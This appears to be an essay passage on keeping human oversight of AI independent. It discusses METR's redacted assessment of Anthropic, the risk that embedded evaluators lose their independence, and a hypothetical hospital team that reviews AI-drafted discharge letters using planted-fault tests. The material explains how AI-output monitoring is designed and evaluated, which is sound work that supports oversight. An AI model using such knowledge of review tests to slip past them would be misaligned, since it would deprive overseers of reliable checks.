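A mixed arrangement can run into the same problem. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions, which is a real protection, but readers have to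 trust METR's judgment because they cannot see what it was based on.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several outside organisations to verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei also wants legislation to provide for evaluators with "employee-like access".

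However, good access does not make reviewers independent. People who spend months inside a company may come to share its assumptions, and people who help design a tool may become attached to it. The builders can also bias the review before it starts, because they decide what information to leave off the reviewers' screen.

Organisations can limit this by separating the design of the tools from the tests of whether oversight works. Builders can explain how the system fails and write software that shows reviewers what it did. Someone outside the team should write the test faults, choose the random samples, set the pass mark and publish the results. That person should also sometimes work from the raw records, in case the review software leaves something out. If the builders also control the tests, the team is builder-led even if the organisation calls it something else. Keeping the tests separate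 lets builders share in the design without judging their own work.

### A hypothetical review team

Suppose the hospital department that checks AI-drafted discharge letters has eight reviewers and a programmer, and decides to adapt ARC's practices.

The team keeps a shared record of its decisions about what counts as a fault. Each entry gives the reason, the date and who decided, and links to the letter that raised the question. NLS recorded who last changed each paragraph or line of code, and when. Engelbart joked in 1999 that he could find a new bug by asking to see everything Fred had changed. The hospital's reviewers could similarly list every rule they changed in the month before they started missing wrong doses.

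Each routine has a named owner. The reviewer who owns the check on medicines can revise it, ask the programmer for software to support it, and drop steps that no longer help. If two reviewers disagree about a dose, the owner decides, so they do not keep contradicting each other as the German tutors did.

The programmer cannot release a change to the review software until the rota includes time for everyone to learn it. ARC's own staff said they wanted to improve but stayed away from seminars, so the hospital schedules the training during working hours and counts that time as part of the work of making the change.

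When the supplier offers a new AI model, the department keeps the old one until the reviewers pass a test. A tester from another hospital checks 800 letters drafted by the new model and plants a fault in 200 of them. Each reviewer gets 100 letters, 25 of them faulty. At five minutes a letter, the test takes each reviewer just over eight hours. If the team finds 160 of the 200 faults, its recognition rate is 80 per cent, and the true figure probably lies between 74 and 85 per cent.

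Faults are much more common in this test than in real work, which makes reviewers more likely to catch them. The department therefore compares the result with the team's score on a similar test of the old model. If the team does clearly worse, or rejects many more good letters, the department delays the new model while the reviewers train or the programmer improves the reviewers' tools.

Waiting can also cause harm. If the new model writes far fewer faulty letters, fewer may reach patients even though the reviewers catch a smaller share. So the owner of the waiting rule needs the power to make exceptions, and should record the reason for each one, because managers under pressure to save money will ask for many.

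To test whether the scheme works, the hospital could compare this department with a similar one that uses the same models and gets the same extra money and staff time, but spends them on ordinary training and more time reading letters. After a year, and perhaps three changes of model, the outside tester would hide 200 faults in each department's normal work. If the first department found 160 and the second 140, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

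The scheme would have failed if the first department found no more faults than the second, however much the reviewers liked their tools. It would also have failed if the first department's recognition rate fell with each new model, because the purpose was to keep reviewers competent as the AI changed. The hospital should also count it as a failure if managers cancelled the training whenever letters piled up, because the scheme has to work in a busy department.
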